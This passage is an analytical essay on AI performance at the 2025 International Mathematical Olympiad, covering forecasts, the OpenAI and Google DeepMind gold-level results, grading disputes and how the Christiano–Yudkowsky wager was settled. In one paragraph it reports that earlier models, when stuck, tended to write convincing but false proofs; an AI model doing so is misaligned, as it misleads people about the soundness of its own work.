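Epoch AI's forecast supports this reading, since it left out most of those doubts. Just before the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, assuming Google DeepMind released a result. It ignored the time limit because it thought engineers could usually make a system faster once it worked. Someone who accepted the 70% and considered AlphaProof the only serious candidate would reach the market's 45% by giving a 64% chance that Google DeepMind would publish a result that met the time limit (0.45/0.70).

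Epoch AI expected much less from language models. It gave a 60% chance that at least one, most likely Deep Think, would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. It gave a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a really creative solution to any problem. It did not think a gold for AlphaProof would necessarily mean much, because the system might win it by grinding through problems that didn't require insight.

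People at OpenAI were unsure too, as three members of its Olympiad team said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. In Wei's first week at the company, his colleague Noam Brown asked him when a model would win gold, and Wei thought it "really unlikely in 2025". The ideas behind their system began to come together only about six months before the contest, when the market was near its peak, and the final push began about two months before the contest. The traders could not see this work, and some of Wei's colleagues doubted that it would succeed.

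About two months before the Olympiad, Brown wanted to bet on gold. Another researcher at OpenAI told him there was "really no chance" and said he would gladly take odds of two to one against it, which implies a probability below one third. The researcher never placed the bet because he felt that betting against his own company's team would be bad for morale.

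## What did AI systems do at the 2025 Olympiad?

Brown would have won the bet his colleague declined. On 19 July 2025, three days after the students sat their second paper, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and scored nothing on problem 6. Both wrote their proofs in natural language and, according to their developers, kept to the students' time limit.

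AI systems could not compete officially, so neither company received a medal. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher than the models, and five of those had full marks, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). About 45 students scored 35 points, the same as the models.

### OpenAI's experimental model

Wei announced the result in a series of posts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced much of the series in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei said that the model had read the official problem statements and worked for two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. His team told Sequoia Capital that they waited for the problems to appear online after the students had finished, then gave the problems to the model at about one in the morning.

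The team trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and was also used to train o1 and o3. Wei and Brown said they had found better ways to apply it to "hard-to-verify" tasks such as proofs, which have no short answer for a computer to check. They did not explain how they scored the proofs during training.

They also gave the model far more computing power while it worked. According to Brown, o1 thought for seconds and the new model thought for hours. It also tried several approaches in parallel, using what he called a multi-agent component. He would not give details of the technique, and the team did not say how many attempts the model made at each problem or how it chose which one to submit.

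Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had collected high-quality mathematical material for training, in a post linked from Jiang's thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) on the Lean community's forum. But he said the model did not look up any documents during the contest. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

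On problem 6, the model worked for a long time and then gave no answer. Wei considered this encouraging, because earlier models usually produced a convincing but false proof when they were stuck. The team could watch the model's working in real time. Brown could not follow the mathematics, but he noticed that the model often wrote "good" when it seemed confident and used question marks when it did not.

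### Gemini Deep Think

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's 2025 model, unlike its 2024 systems, read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the four-and-a-half-hour limit. Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before giving a final answer.

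Luong and Lockhart disclose three other kinds of help. The company gave this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning, using data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It gave the model access to a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems. It also added general advice on approaching Olympiad problems to the model's instructions. The post does not make clear whether the model only learned from these solutions in training or could also consult them during the contest.

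| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 (problems 1–5) | 35 (problems 1–5) |
| Time, as stated | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools or internet | None | None |
| Parallel work | Yes, with no details | Yes, exploring and combining several solutions |
| Mathematical material | Selected data for training | Theorem-proving data and a collection of solutions |
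| Hints | None disclosed | General advice on Olympiad problems |
| Markers | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |

The two models wrote very different proofs. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two academics who often criticise claims about AI, compared them in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Davis and Marcus, 2025). On problem 2, a geometry problem, Gemini gave the kind of classical argument that they thought the problem's setters had in mind. OpenAI's model turned the figure into equations and produced more than 300 lines of algebra. Gemini's prose was smooth, while OpenAI's model wrote in fragments with repeated self-reassurance. Wei called OpenAI's style "a little atrocious". His team could have asked ChatGPT to tidy the proofs, but published the originals for transparency.

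### Who marked the proofs?

Three former IMO medallists from outside OpenAI marked each of the company's proofs, and all three had to agree. OpenAI chose and paid them, and they did not have the IMO's confidential marking schemes. Brown said that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on natural language, and he said nobody offered it a natural-language option.

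Google DeepMind had the IMO's cooperation. Luong and Lockhart say that IMO coordinators graded Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the students' scripts. They quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Gemini's score of 35 points and calling the solutions "astonishing in many respects". But a note at the end of their post says that the IMO checked only the answers, not the system or process that produced them. Davis and Marcus wrote that Gemini ran under the IMO's supervision, which goes further than Google's account.

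Some who marked the students' scripts doubted that "officially graded" was a fair description. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader called such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual coordinators is not the same as using a process endorsed by all the contest's officials. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, another grader recalled company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Normally, coordinators also compare their marks with one another and with a problem captain. Neither grader says which company's staff were at the party, so their accounts do not show how the coordinators marked Gemini's proofs.

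Both companies published their proofs, so others can check them. One reader of the coordinator's post checked both models' solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all of them to earn 7 points, although OpenAI's solution to problem 4 had a long stretch that repeated itself without making progress. Davis and Marcus also accepted all five solutions from each model as correct. The scores are therefore much less in doubt than the conditions under which the models earned them.

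The timing of the announcements caused a separate quarrel. The volunteer grader complained that a company had published its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Willison (2025) quotes both sides in a commentary on Google's post. Brown said an IMO board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited longer because the IMO board originally wanted independent experts to verify all results first.

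### How much do the conditions matter?

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and former IMO gold medallist, argued that AI does not have a single level of ability that a contest can reveal. He imagined a team leader who changes the rules for six students. The leader might allow them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks, software and the internet. The students might work on the same problem together and tell each other which approaches failed, while the leader steers them towards promising methods. The leader might submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough.

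The students would still have written every solution, but Tao thought a team that could not always win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these altered rules. He concluded that people should be careful about simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI and students, unless somebody other than the companies sets the test conditions. He would not comment on any self-reported result from a company that had not disclosed its method before the contest. Davis and Marcus took this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI, but Tao added that his remarks were not about any single result.

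Several of Tao's changes describe Google DeepMind's 2024 attempt, which had extra time and translated problems. In 2025, both companies ruled out extra time, translated problems and outside tools. But each model carried out work in parallel, which resembles a team sharing its efforts, and Google DeepMind gave its model general hints. Many models also produce several solutions and grade them to pick the strongest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares this to students working separately and handing in the best answer, and adds that human scores would probably improve under that rule. A company whose model had failed could also have said nothing, whereas the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero.

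One reply to Tao was that these details matter mainly for comparing systems of similar strength. A company that can run many copies of a model at once in a contest can also do so in ordinary use, so the ability is real even if the contest is unequal. Generous rules also don't help someone who cannot do the mathematics, and most school students would still score zero with extra time, teammates and general hints.

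This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that AI could write such proofs in July 2025. Choosing the best of many attempts also takes skill, since the model has to recognise a sound proof, and models had been very bad at this in the spring. But 35 points still does not mean the same for a machine as for a student. To judge how far AI had overtaken people, or which company was ahead, a reader would need to know the number of attempts, the amount of computing used and the method of selection.

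### Other systems on the same problems

Harmonic soon announced that its theorem prover, Aristotle, had also solved problems 1 to 5. The problems had been translated into Lean by hand, and Lean checked the proofs. ByteDance reported 30 points, a silver-medal score, for its Lean system Seed-Prover, which solved four problems completely and another partly in three days. It finished solving a fifth problem after the contest.

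Publicly available models did much worse. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 13 points, according to Davis and Marcus. No other model it tested averaged more than 7. Gemini's score also took a lot of computing power, because for each solution that MathArena marked, the model generated 32 candidates and compared them with one another in a knockout tournament.

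Two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, then reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems without further training when they used a multi-step procedure and carefully written instructions. They also gave it hints for two problems, suggesting induction (proving each case from the one before) for problem 1 and coordinate geometry for problem 2. Huang and Yang could already have known which methods would work, so this was an easier test than the one the two companies described. But the result suggests that the public model was already closer to gold than its 13 points implied.

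### Five accessible problems and a brutal one

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about progress in AI because of the problems the jury happened to choose. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on the MOHS scale, where 5 is very easy for an Olympiad problem and 50 is "brutal". The ratings are one person's judgement, but Epoch AI considers them the closest thing to an authoritative opinion.

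| Problem | Subject | Rating | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Long, laborious work |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Following the obvious steps |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Going through a fair number of cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Following the obvious steps |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof |

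The 2025 paper had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. Chen rated the other five problems 25 or lower for difficulty, and only one other paper since 2000 had at least five problems rated that low. Problem 6 was unusually hard, and Chen rated it 50, a rating given to only two other problems since 2000.

AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five at the 2025 Olympiad. In May, Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 for difficulty, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. Epoch AI therefore thought the contest could show only that the new models' ability lay somewhere between 25 and 50. It could not show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, because the exam had no problem rated close to 40.

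The solutions support this view. Problem 3 concerns functions *f* on the positive whole numbers for which *f*(*a*) divides *b*<sup>*a*</sup> − *f*(*b*)<sup>*f*(*a*)</sup> for every *a* and *b*. A solver can therefore learn a great deal by substituting convenient values. Setting *a* and *b* both to *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*<sup>*n*</sup>. Substituting primes then shows that either *f*(*n*) is always *n*, or *f*(*p*) = 1 for every odd prime *p*.

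In the second case, suppose some odd prime *r* divides *f*(*n*). Setting *a* = *n* and *b* = *r* shows that *r* must divide *r*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1, which is impossible because *r* divides *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. So *f*(*n*) has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2. A little more work of the same kind shows that *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*. Both models used this approach, as most people would.

Problem 1 was the easiest for people but harder for the models, and no public model solved it in MathArena's test. Given *n* lines that together cover a triangular array of dots, the task is to find how many can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. When *n* is at least 4, one line must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, so a person can keep shrinking the triangle until *n* is 3 and check that case. The models proved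 the same step with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspected that they lacked the spatial intuition to see it and needed extra thinking time to find another way to prove it.

Problem 6 asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, although the obvious guess is 4,048. No language model found this number, and proving that it is the minimum is harder still. Only 6 of the 630 students solved the problem, and only 55 others earned partial credit.

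Chen had reason to think the exam was easy before he knew the results. He was a coordinator for problem 3 and, writing as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, recalls solving it in about an hour before breakfast. He usually feels lucky to solve a problem 3 within four and a half hours, so he expected high medal thresholds. The students' results confirmed this, with gold requiring 35 points. Epoch AI was therefore not calling the problems easy simply because a machine had solved them.

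But the result is harder to dismiss because it exceeded Epoch AI's own forecast. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave language models little chance of solving problem 3, and two of them solved it and four other problems. The easy exam explains part of the surprise, but Epoch AI had also underestimated how consistently the new models would perform.

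Epoch AI identified reliability as the real achievement. Each model could submit only one solution to each problem, and all five had to be free of gaps. If the chances were independent, a model with a 60% chance of solving each problem would solve all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and a model with a 90% chance would do so about 59% of the time. Going from occasional success on medium problems to five complete proofs is therefore a large improvement, even if none of the five required a new kind of reasoning.

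### Was the method more important than the score?

OpenAI emphasized that a general language model had done this. Brown contrasted the model with programs for Go and poker, which researchers spend years building to master one narrow task. He said the team had used general-purpose techniques throughout and expected to apply them elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system".

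If that is right, the difficulty of the exam matters less. A theorem prover that solves five easy problems may be useless outside mathematics, but a method that teaches a model to produce long, sound arguments without an answer key might also help with science, law or planning. Epoch AI made a similar point about reliability, since experts can judge the results of many valuable tasks but computers cannot.

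Davis and Marcus saw little reason to assume that the techniques would work on other kinds of problem, because neither company had explained why its model was so much better than earlier ones. They also thought the strange style of OpenAI's proofs suggested something other than a standard language model. Other sceptics objected that proofs are a poor example of a task that is hard to verify. Experts nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, and a computer can check one after somebody translates it into Lean. Success with proofs might not carry over to tasks on which experts disagree.

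In September 2025, Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that another advanced version of Deep Think had achieved a gold-level result. They said it built directly on the Olympiad work. This is some evidence that the method was not limited to mathematics. But contest programs are easier to verify than natural-language proofs, because judges can run them on test cases.

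Even within mathematics, the models had not shown that they could do research. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), called an AI gold "immensely impressive" but noted that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Wei made the same comparison and estimated that a research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours of work, a thousand times as long. A Stanford professor had been sending Brown the same hard problem with each new reasoning model. The Olympiad model could not solve it either, but it was the first to reply that it couldn't.

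## Did the 2025 results meet the terms of the wager?

The 2025 results met the terms of the wager, provided the two companies described their attempts accurately. According to a reader's comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano confirmed the result and the Manifold market resolved to yes. The wager would have been much harder to settle if the first success had come in November or December, because the two men had never agreed on exactly what had to happen by the end of 2025.

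### Two deadlines

Christiano and Yudkowsky had waived the IMO Grand Challenge's open-source rule in November 2021. Both attempts would have failed under that rule because neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had released its model before the contest.

When Yudkowsky objected to that rule, he also changed the event being forecast. He stood by a probability of more than 16% for the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", and he would have accepted a result on past Olympiad problems that the system had not trained on. Christiano's forecast was about whether an AI built before an Olympiad could win gold at it. A system finished in October 2025 could therefore meet Yudkowsky's condition without counting toward Christiano's.

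The market's description quoted both versions. In July 2024, its creator changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025" to clarify the question, but this moved it closer to Yudkowsky's version. When traders on Manifold pointed out the contradiction, the creator decided to keep the end-of-2025 deadline unless Yudkowsky said otherwise. The creator would accept confirmation from either man, even if the other disagreed, but would first give them time to confer.

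One commenter on Manifold, who had decided not to bet, thought this made it too easy for the market to resolve to yes. Solutions appear online almost as soon as the contest ends, so a model finished late in the year would probably have been trained on them. If a company claimed to have filtered them out, the commenter was at most 20% sure that both men would reject the claim.

Early in 2025, traders also argued about whether the 2024 problems could count. One wanted to give them to OpenAI's new reasoning models and count a success if the models had not seen the problems before. Another replied that those models had not existed before the 2024 contest, and bet 10,000 units of play money against a gold. Christiano wrote on Manifold that he agreed with the second trader and expected Yudkowsky to agree too. Someone else worried that Christiano or Yudkowsky would eventually admit to losing under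 the literal terms of the bet but claim to have been right in spirit.

Yudkowsky said little about any of this. When a trader asked how likely he was to rule on difficult cases, he answered on Manifold that he and Christiano would probably "figure out how that settled from our own viewpoints". He said he hoped they would write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

In July 2025, Christiano explained on Manifold how the confusion had arisen. Both men had mentioned the end of 2025 early in their conversation, before Christiano looked at any problems. When he needed a precise event, he used the Grand Challenge's definition and raised his forecast to 8%, and Yudkowsky never offered another definition. Christiano thought he would have said 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until the end of the year. He would not have liked Yudkowsky claiming victory on that basis,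 but he would not have called it crazy, since they would have been predicting different events.

Christiano considered one other reading, in which an AI could attempt any past Olympiad at any time. He said this was "obviously not what we had in mind" and would have deserved a much higher probability. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2021 comment, in which he mentioned past problems. Christiano was entitled to say what he had predicted, but it is not clear that Yudkowsky had accepted the same definition.

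The difference would have affected the score. With Christiano at 10% and Yudkowsky at 16%, a gold would have earned Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.10), or about 0.68 bits, instead of one bit. Both companies announced their results within a week of the contest. If an AI built before the Olympiad won gold at it, the capability also existed by the end of the year, so a result that met the stricter reading also met the looser one.

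### What Christiano required

Christiano had posted his conditions by 12 July 2025. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough of the 2025 problems to win gold. According to Epoch AI, the students sat their first paper on 15 July.

He accepted both formal and natural-language proofs. Developers who used a formal language could translate the problems by hand, as long as the translation would not have helped a human contestant. If a problem asked for an unknown number, the AI had to find it. Neither company used formal proofs in 2025, so these conditions did not apply.

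The time limit was four and a half hours for each day's three problems. Christiano had a rule for companies that reported times only for the problems they had solved. If a system solved problem 4 almost instantly and then solved one of the other two problems from that day, he would assume that it had divided the remaining time equally between those two. The second solution would therefore count only if it took no more than about two and a quarter hours.

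He defined "built" to mean that, by the deadline, the software had been written, the computers existed, and somebody had chosen the settings for the attempt. The developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems.

| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System fixed before 15 July | Presumed, since it announced the result on 19 July | Presumed, since it announced the result on 21 July |
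| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Company's word | Company's word |
| Formal or natural-language proofs | Natural language; anyone can read them | Natural language; anyone can read them |
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Five, marked by medallists it hired | Five, marked by IMO coordinators |
| One submitted proof for each problem | Yes, in the published solutions | Yes, in the published solutions |
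| No picking the best of many separate attempts | Number of attempts not disclosed | Number of attempts not disclosed |

### The proofs

Gold required 35 points and Christiano allowed no partial credit, so each model needed all five of its solutions to be complete. A serious gap in any one of them would have reduced its score to 28.

Christiano would let a company mark its own proofs and accept the result if it looked defensible, and he was "not really looking to quibble with 6 points vs 7 points". If the marks were seriously in doubt, he would estimate the probability that the solutions deserved gold, assuming a capable team leader argued the AI's case before the jury. One sceptical reader quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) was willing to believe in roughly this level of performance, but thought fairer judges might have put the score slightly below the gold threshold. Under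 Christiano's rule, the result would probably still have counted as gold if those judges had taken off only a point.

OpenAI might have had trouble with one condition. Christiano said he would lean towards pessimism if a proof was so unlike a contestant's, for example in its length, that nobody could say how the jury would treat it. OpenAI's solution to problem 2 contained more than 300 lines of algebra. But contestants do sometimes solve geometry problems with coordinates, so the method was familiar, and the readers who checked the proof accepted it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) argues that if OpenAI's published proofs had contained a mistake serious enough to lose marks, somebody would probably have found it within a few days.

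Google DeepMind's proofs did not raise this problem. The IMO's president said the graders found them clear and precise, and most of them easy to follow. Christiano would concede if any one company succeeded, so doubts about OpenAI's style alone could not have decided the wager.

### What depends on the companies' word

Christiano thought the time limit was the condition most likely to cause problems. If a company did not say how long its system had run, he planned to ask before assuming it had taken too long. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both said they had kept to the limit. But the IMO checked only Google DeepMind's answers, and nobody outside OpenAI supervised its run.

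Christiano's conditions did not limit how much computing a system could do in the time allowed. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes a prediction, made with 80% confidence, that the run cost more than $1 million. Even if that is right, the cost would not have broken any of the conditions.

The rule against repeated attempts is harder to check. The terms allowed a single system to generate many candidate proofs and choose one of them. It could also divide its computers among a hundred approaches, as long as an automatic rule selected the answer. But a company could not run a hundred systems, or make a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each, and report only the one that won gold. Both models worked on several lines of reasoning in parallel, which the terms allow.

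Reporting only the best of several attempts can greatly raise the chance of a gold. If a model had only an 8% chance of solving all five problems in one attempt, developers who made ten independent attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one gold. In its announcement, OpenAI says that it evaluated "our models" on the problems, then describes the score of one model. That may be only loose wording, but OpenAI does not say there whether it also tested other models that fell short of gold.

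It is also unclear when each company chose its final settings. Christiano had decided to give developers the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week of the contest and nothing suggested that they had changed the system after a failure. OpenAI announced its result three days after the second paper, and Willison linked to the announcement on 19 July. Google DeepMind announced five days after the paper, but Hassabis's explanation of why it had not done so on Friday, 18 July, suggests that it already had a result by then. These dates make tampering less likely but do not rule it out, because a few days would be enough to rerun a model or change its instructions.

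Google DeepMind had also given its model general hints and a collection of solved problems. Christiano's conditions do not mention such help. If the company prepared this material before 15 July, it was part of the system. The hints would have broken the terms only if somebody had written them after reading the 2025 problems, and the company describes them as general advice.

Tao's objections about undisclosed methods therefore apply to some of the wager's conditions, but Christiano had decided in advance how much trust to extend. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that outright cheating by OpenAI is unlikely, because people might expose it and the company would later have to produce a model with the abilities it had claimed. This argument is weaker for a few undisclosed reruns, which would be easier to hide. Still, one valid gold was enough, so the wager was settled wrongly only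 if both companies broke a condition.

### The settlement

The market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought the result already satisfied Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability.

A later reply reads, "The market has now resolved to yes, with Paul confirming." It does not quote Christiano, give a date, or identify which company's result he accepted. The reply was online by October 2025, so he must have confirmed between 19 July and then. It does not mention a ruling by Yudkowsky, and the market did not need one. Under the scoring in Christiano's 2022 post, Yudkowsky earned one bit.

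Some copies of the market page give a different date, "resolved Dec 9", which comes from a separate version of the question that Manifold let people trade on for cash prizes for a time. Manifold closed the cash version because it had been set up in haste and its resolution criteria were "not really good enough", then resolved it as "N/A", meaning neither yes nor no. A copy of the page on Manifold shows that the label was already there in January 2025, so the date is 9 December 2024. The play-money market stayed open until Christiano confirmed the gold.

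Other markets on almost the same event resolved differently. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some people outside the company could use the model before the contest, and it resolved to no on 29 July. One trader objected that Huang and Yang had just obtained five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the market's creator refused to count them because the researchers had given the model hints. The creator promised that if somebody found instructions that produced gold in 2025 and then gold or nearly gold in 2026 with the same models, "yes" bettors would receive twice what they would have won.

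Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows how much the choice of judge could matter. People had traded about $1 million on whether any AI would win gold by the end of the year, but the question left the decision to the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a separate competition for AI mathematics. In late trades, a share that would pay a dollar for "yes" cost a tenth of a cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the required score, but traders evidently did not expect either source to declare a winner.

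### The hardest problem

One of Christiano's forecasts also came out in his favor in 2025, though it earned him no credit against Yudkowsky. He had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads at 4%. His rule normally treated problem 6 as the hardest, but its exceptions for geometry and algebra selected problem 3 in 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Hardest under the rule | Result |
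|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Number theory | Combinatorics | 6 | No AI solution reported |
| 2023 | Algebra | Geometry | 3 | No AI solution reported |
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | 3 | AlphaProof failed |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | 6 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind failed |

The terms came closest to being met in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6. If the rule had always chosen problem 6, Christiano would have had to rely on the time limit, because AlphaProof took far longer than a contestant could. He didn't need to, because the rule made an exception for algebra. The exception worked as he had intended, since AlphaProof solved the problem through a long analysis of cases and made no progress on the combinatorics.

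The 2025 result was clearer. Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem of the kind Christiano had expected to be very hard for machines.

Christiano lost his forecast on gold, and being right that an AI would not solve the hardest problem does not change that. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* concludes that the outcome of the wager was not "super clear cut", because his doubts had largely been about whether an AI would solve that problem. He was more confident in that forecast than in the one on gold, but he had separated the two in 2021 because he realised that a machine might win gold without solving the hardest problem.

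Christiano could not have gained much from the hardest problem anyway. If Yudkowsky had doubled this forecast too, from 4% to 8%, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.96/0.92), or about 0.06 bits. Yudkowsky gave no number, so their forecasts could not be compared.

### The side forecasts

Christiano had said that if an AI won gold, it would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, which left about 80% for a lower score. Both winning models solved five. He had suggested that Yudkowsky might put the chance of a perfect score at 50%. With those numbers, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.80/0.50), or 0.68 bits, about two thirds of what he lost on the gold medal.

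Yudkowsky would still have come out ahead if the two forecasts were combined, but by only a third of a bit. Christiano would have given a gold without a perfect score a probability of 0.08 × 0.8, or 6.4%, and Yudkowsky would have given it 0.16 × 0.5, or 8%. This comparison is hypothetical because the 50% was Christiano's guess and Yudkowsky never adopted it. The 2025 exam also favoured Christiano, because problem 6 was much harder than the rest.

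His rough 20% for a bronze or silver medal is harder to judge. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned a silver-level 28 points in 2024, but they needed up to three days for some problems, so the result did not count as a medal under the wager's time limit. A commenter under *AI achieves silver medal standard* expected that time to fall quickly, and a year later Google DeepMind reported a gold within the limit. Christiano had imagined a similar course in 2022, in which a team wins a lesser medal one year and returns for gold.

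Christiano had also been 50% confident that any AI solving three or more problems would use one of a fairly narrow class of algorithms. He did not define the class at the time. In July 2025, he wrote that his main concern had been a more traditional theorem prover, such as GPT-f, winning gold in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. The 2025 winners were language models that wrote ordinary prose, and gold required 35 points that year.

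AlphaProof fits Christiano's expectation better. It solved three problems in 2024 by combining a language model with a search for formal proofs, broadly as GPT-f had done. But even people who followed these systems closely disagreed about how to classify them. One trader on Manifold insisted that AlphaProof was "nothing more than LLM" and that tree search was just another way to choose among the model's outputs. Another replied that the search and the training method taken from AlphaZero made it a different kind of system. Without a definition from 2021, Christiano could claim AlphaProof as a success for this forecast, while a critic could cite the two models that won gold as evidence against it.

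## What did each side say the outcome showed, and does the evidence bear it out?

Christiano lost because AI mathematics improved faster than he expected. The explanation he gave shortly before the contest accounts for much of his error. The evidence since then suggests he was wrong mainly about timing, but it does much less to settle the argument about takeoff speed. Yudkowsky's reaction to the result is harder to find.

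### Christiano's explanation

Christiano explained his forecast in a Manifold comment posted by 12 July 2025, which also gave his conditions for conceding. The bet was still undecided, and the market stood at 45%.

Christiano said that his first snap judgement, that 2025 was "totally out of reach", was a classic case of overestimating how difficult tasks are in one's own field. He also blamed adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had picked the one of Christiano's forecasts that he most disagreed with. Christiano did not think this early mistake had much to do with forecasting AI, since he had corrected it within a week without seeing any new progress. He conceded that the same bias and a wish to be consistent had kept his final figure too low, but he thought the more important reason was that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

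The percentile fits the numbers he gave in 2022. He gave gold an 8% chance, which puts it at about the 92nd percentile of the outcomes he imagined, and any medal a 28% chance, which puts the lowest medal at about the 72nd. Progress at the 90th percentile would therefore mean a strong silver just short of gold, which fairly describes what AI had publicly achieved by early July 2025. But he recorded only those two probabilities, so nobody can check whether he would have placed the same progress at the 90th percentile in 2022.

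Christiano's point about adverse selection is sound in principle. Suppose a forecaster makes twenty quick judgements and two of them are badly wrong. An opponent who can choose which one to bet on will choose one of those two, and observers will underrate the other eighteen. But this explains Christiano's original 1% better than his later 8%. After Yudkowsky chose the subject, Christiano looked at old IMO papers and corrected his estimate, so any remaining error came mostly from his own review and his expectations about progress.

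Familiarity with the Olympiad cannot be the whole explanation either, because people without it made the same mistake. The superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament were chosen for general skill at prediction, not for mathematics, and they put the chance of gold at only 2.3%.

After the result, a commenter on LessWrong suggested an explanation for the forecasts that would apply to outsiders and former contestants alike. People seem to estimate how long a machine will take to improve from one score to another by comparing the status of humans with those scores. A student who scores 30% at the Olympiad seems very far from a gold medallist, so forecasters expect the machine to need years. The commenter thought a model that scored 30% had already shown it could do this kind of task, and that more of the same training would raise its score to gold level. David White, who considers himself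 a professional mathematician, described a similar intuition about status. He wrote that when he meets someone with an Olympiad gold, he immediately concludes that the person is much better at mathematics than he is.

### What they said afterwards

Christiano confirmed the result for the Manifold market, but a fuller account by him does not seem to be available. Several web searches found no statement by Yudkowsky on the outcome, but that does not show what he thinks of it. The searches did not cover his 2025 book, its online supplement or MIRI's newsletters, where he may well have discussed it.

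Christiano wanted to bet in large part because he was frustrated at hearing Yudkowsky say that "people like Paul get surprised by reality". The outcome did surprise Christiano, but it should also have surprised Yudkowsky, who had given an 84% chance that no AI would win gold.

Other people disagreed about whether there was anything to learn from the result. Cole Wyeth, a LessWrong user who had bought shares in an AI gold at about 20%, wrote that it "was obviously going to happen" and should not change the mind of anyone who had been paying attention. Garrett Baker replied that expecting something eventually is very different from expecting it at a particular time and from a particular company. He had been fairly confident that Google DeepMind would win gold first, so he considered OpenAI's announcement a reason to change his views substantially, though he did not yet know how.

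### The case for a hard takeoff

One argument that the result favours a hard takeoff is that it came with little warning. Brown, whose team built OpenAI's model, wrote that people at a leading AI company usually know what is coming months before the public does, but that this result used recently developed techniques and surprised many researchers at OpenAI. The project was also small. According to Scientific American, three people decided a few months before the contest to try training a model that could think for hours and write proofs. Brown said Wei had started from "a research idea few believed in".

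Language models also improved very quickly in the months before the contest. In March 2025, most of the models that Petrov and colleagues tested on the USAMO scored 5% or less. Google claimed a score of 49% on the same problems in May, and in July two models scored 83% at the IMO, a comparable exam.

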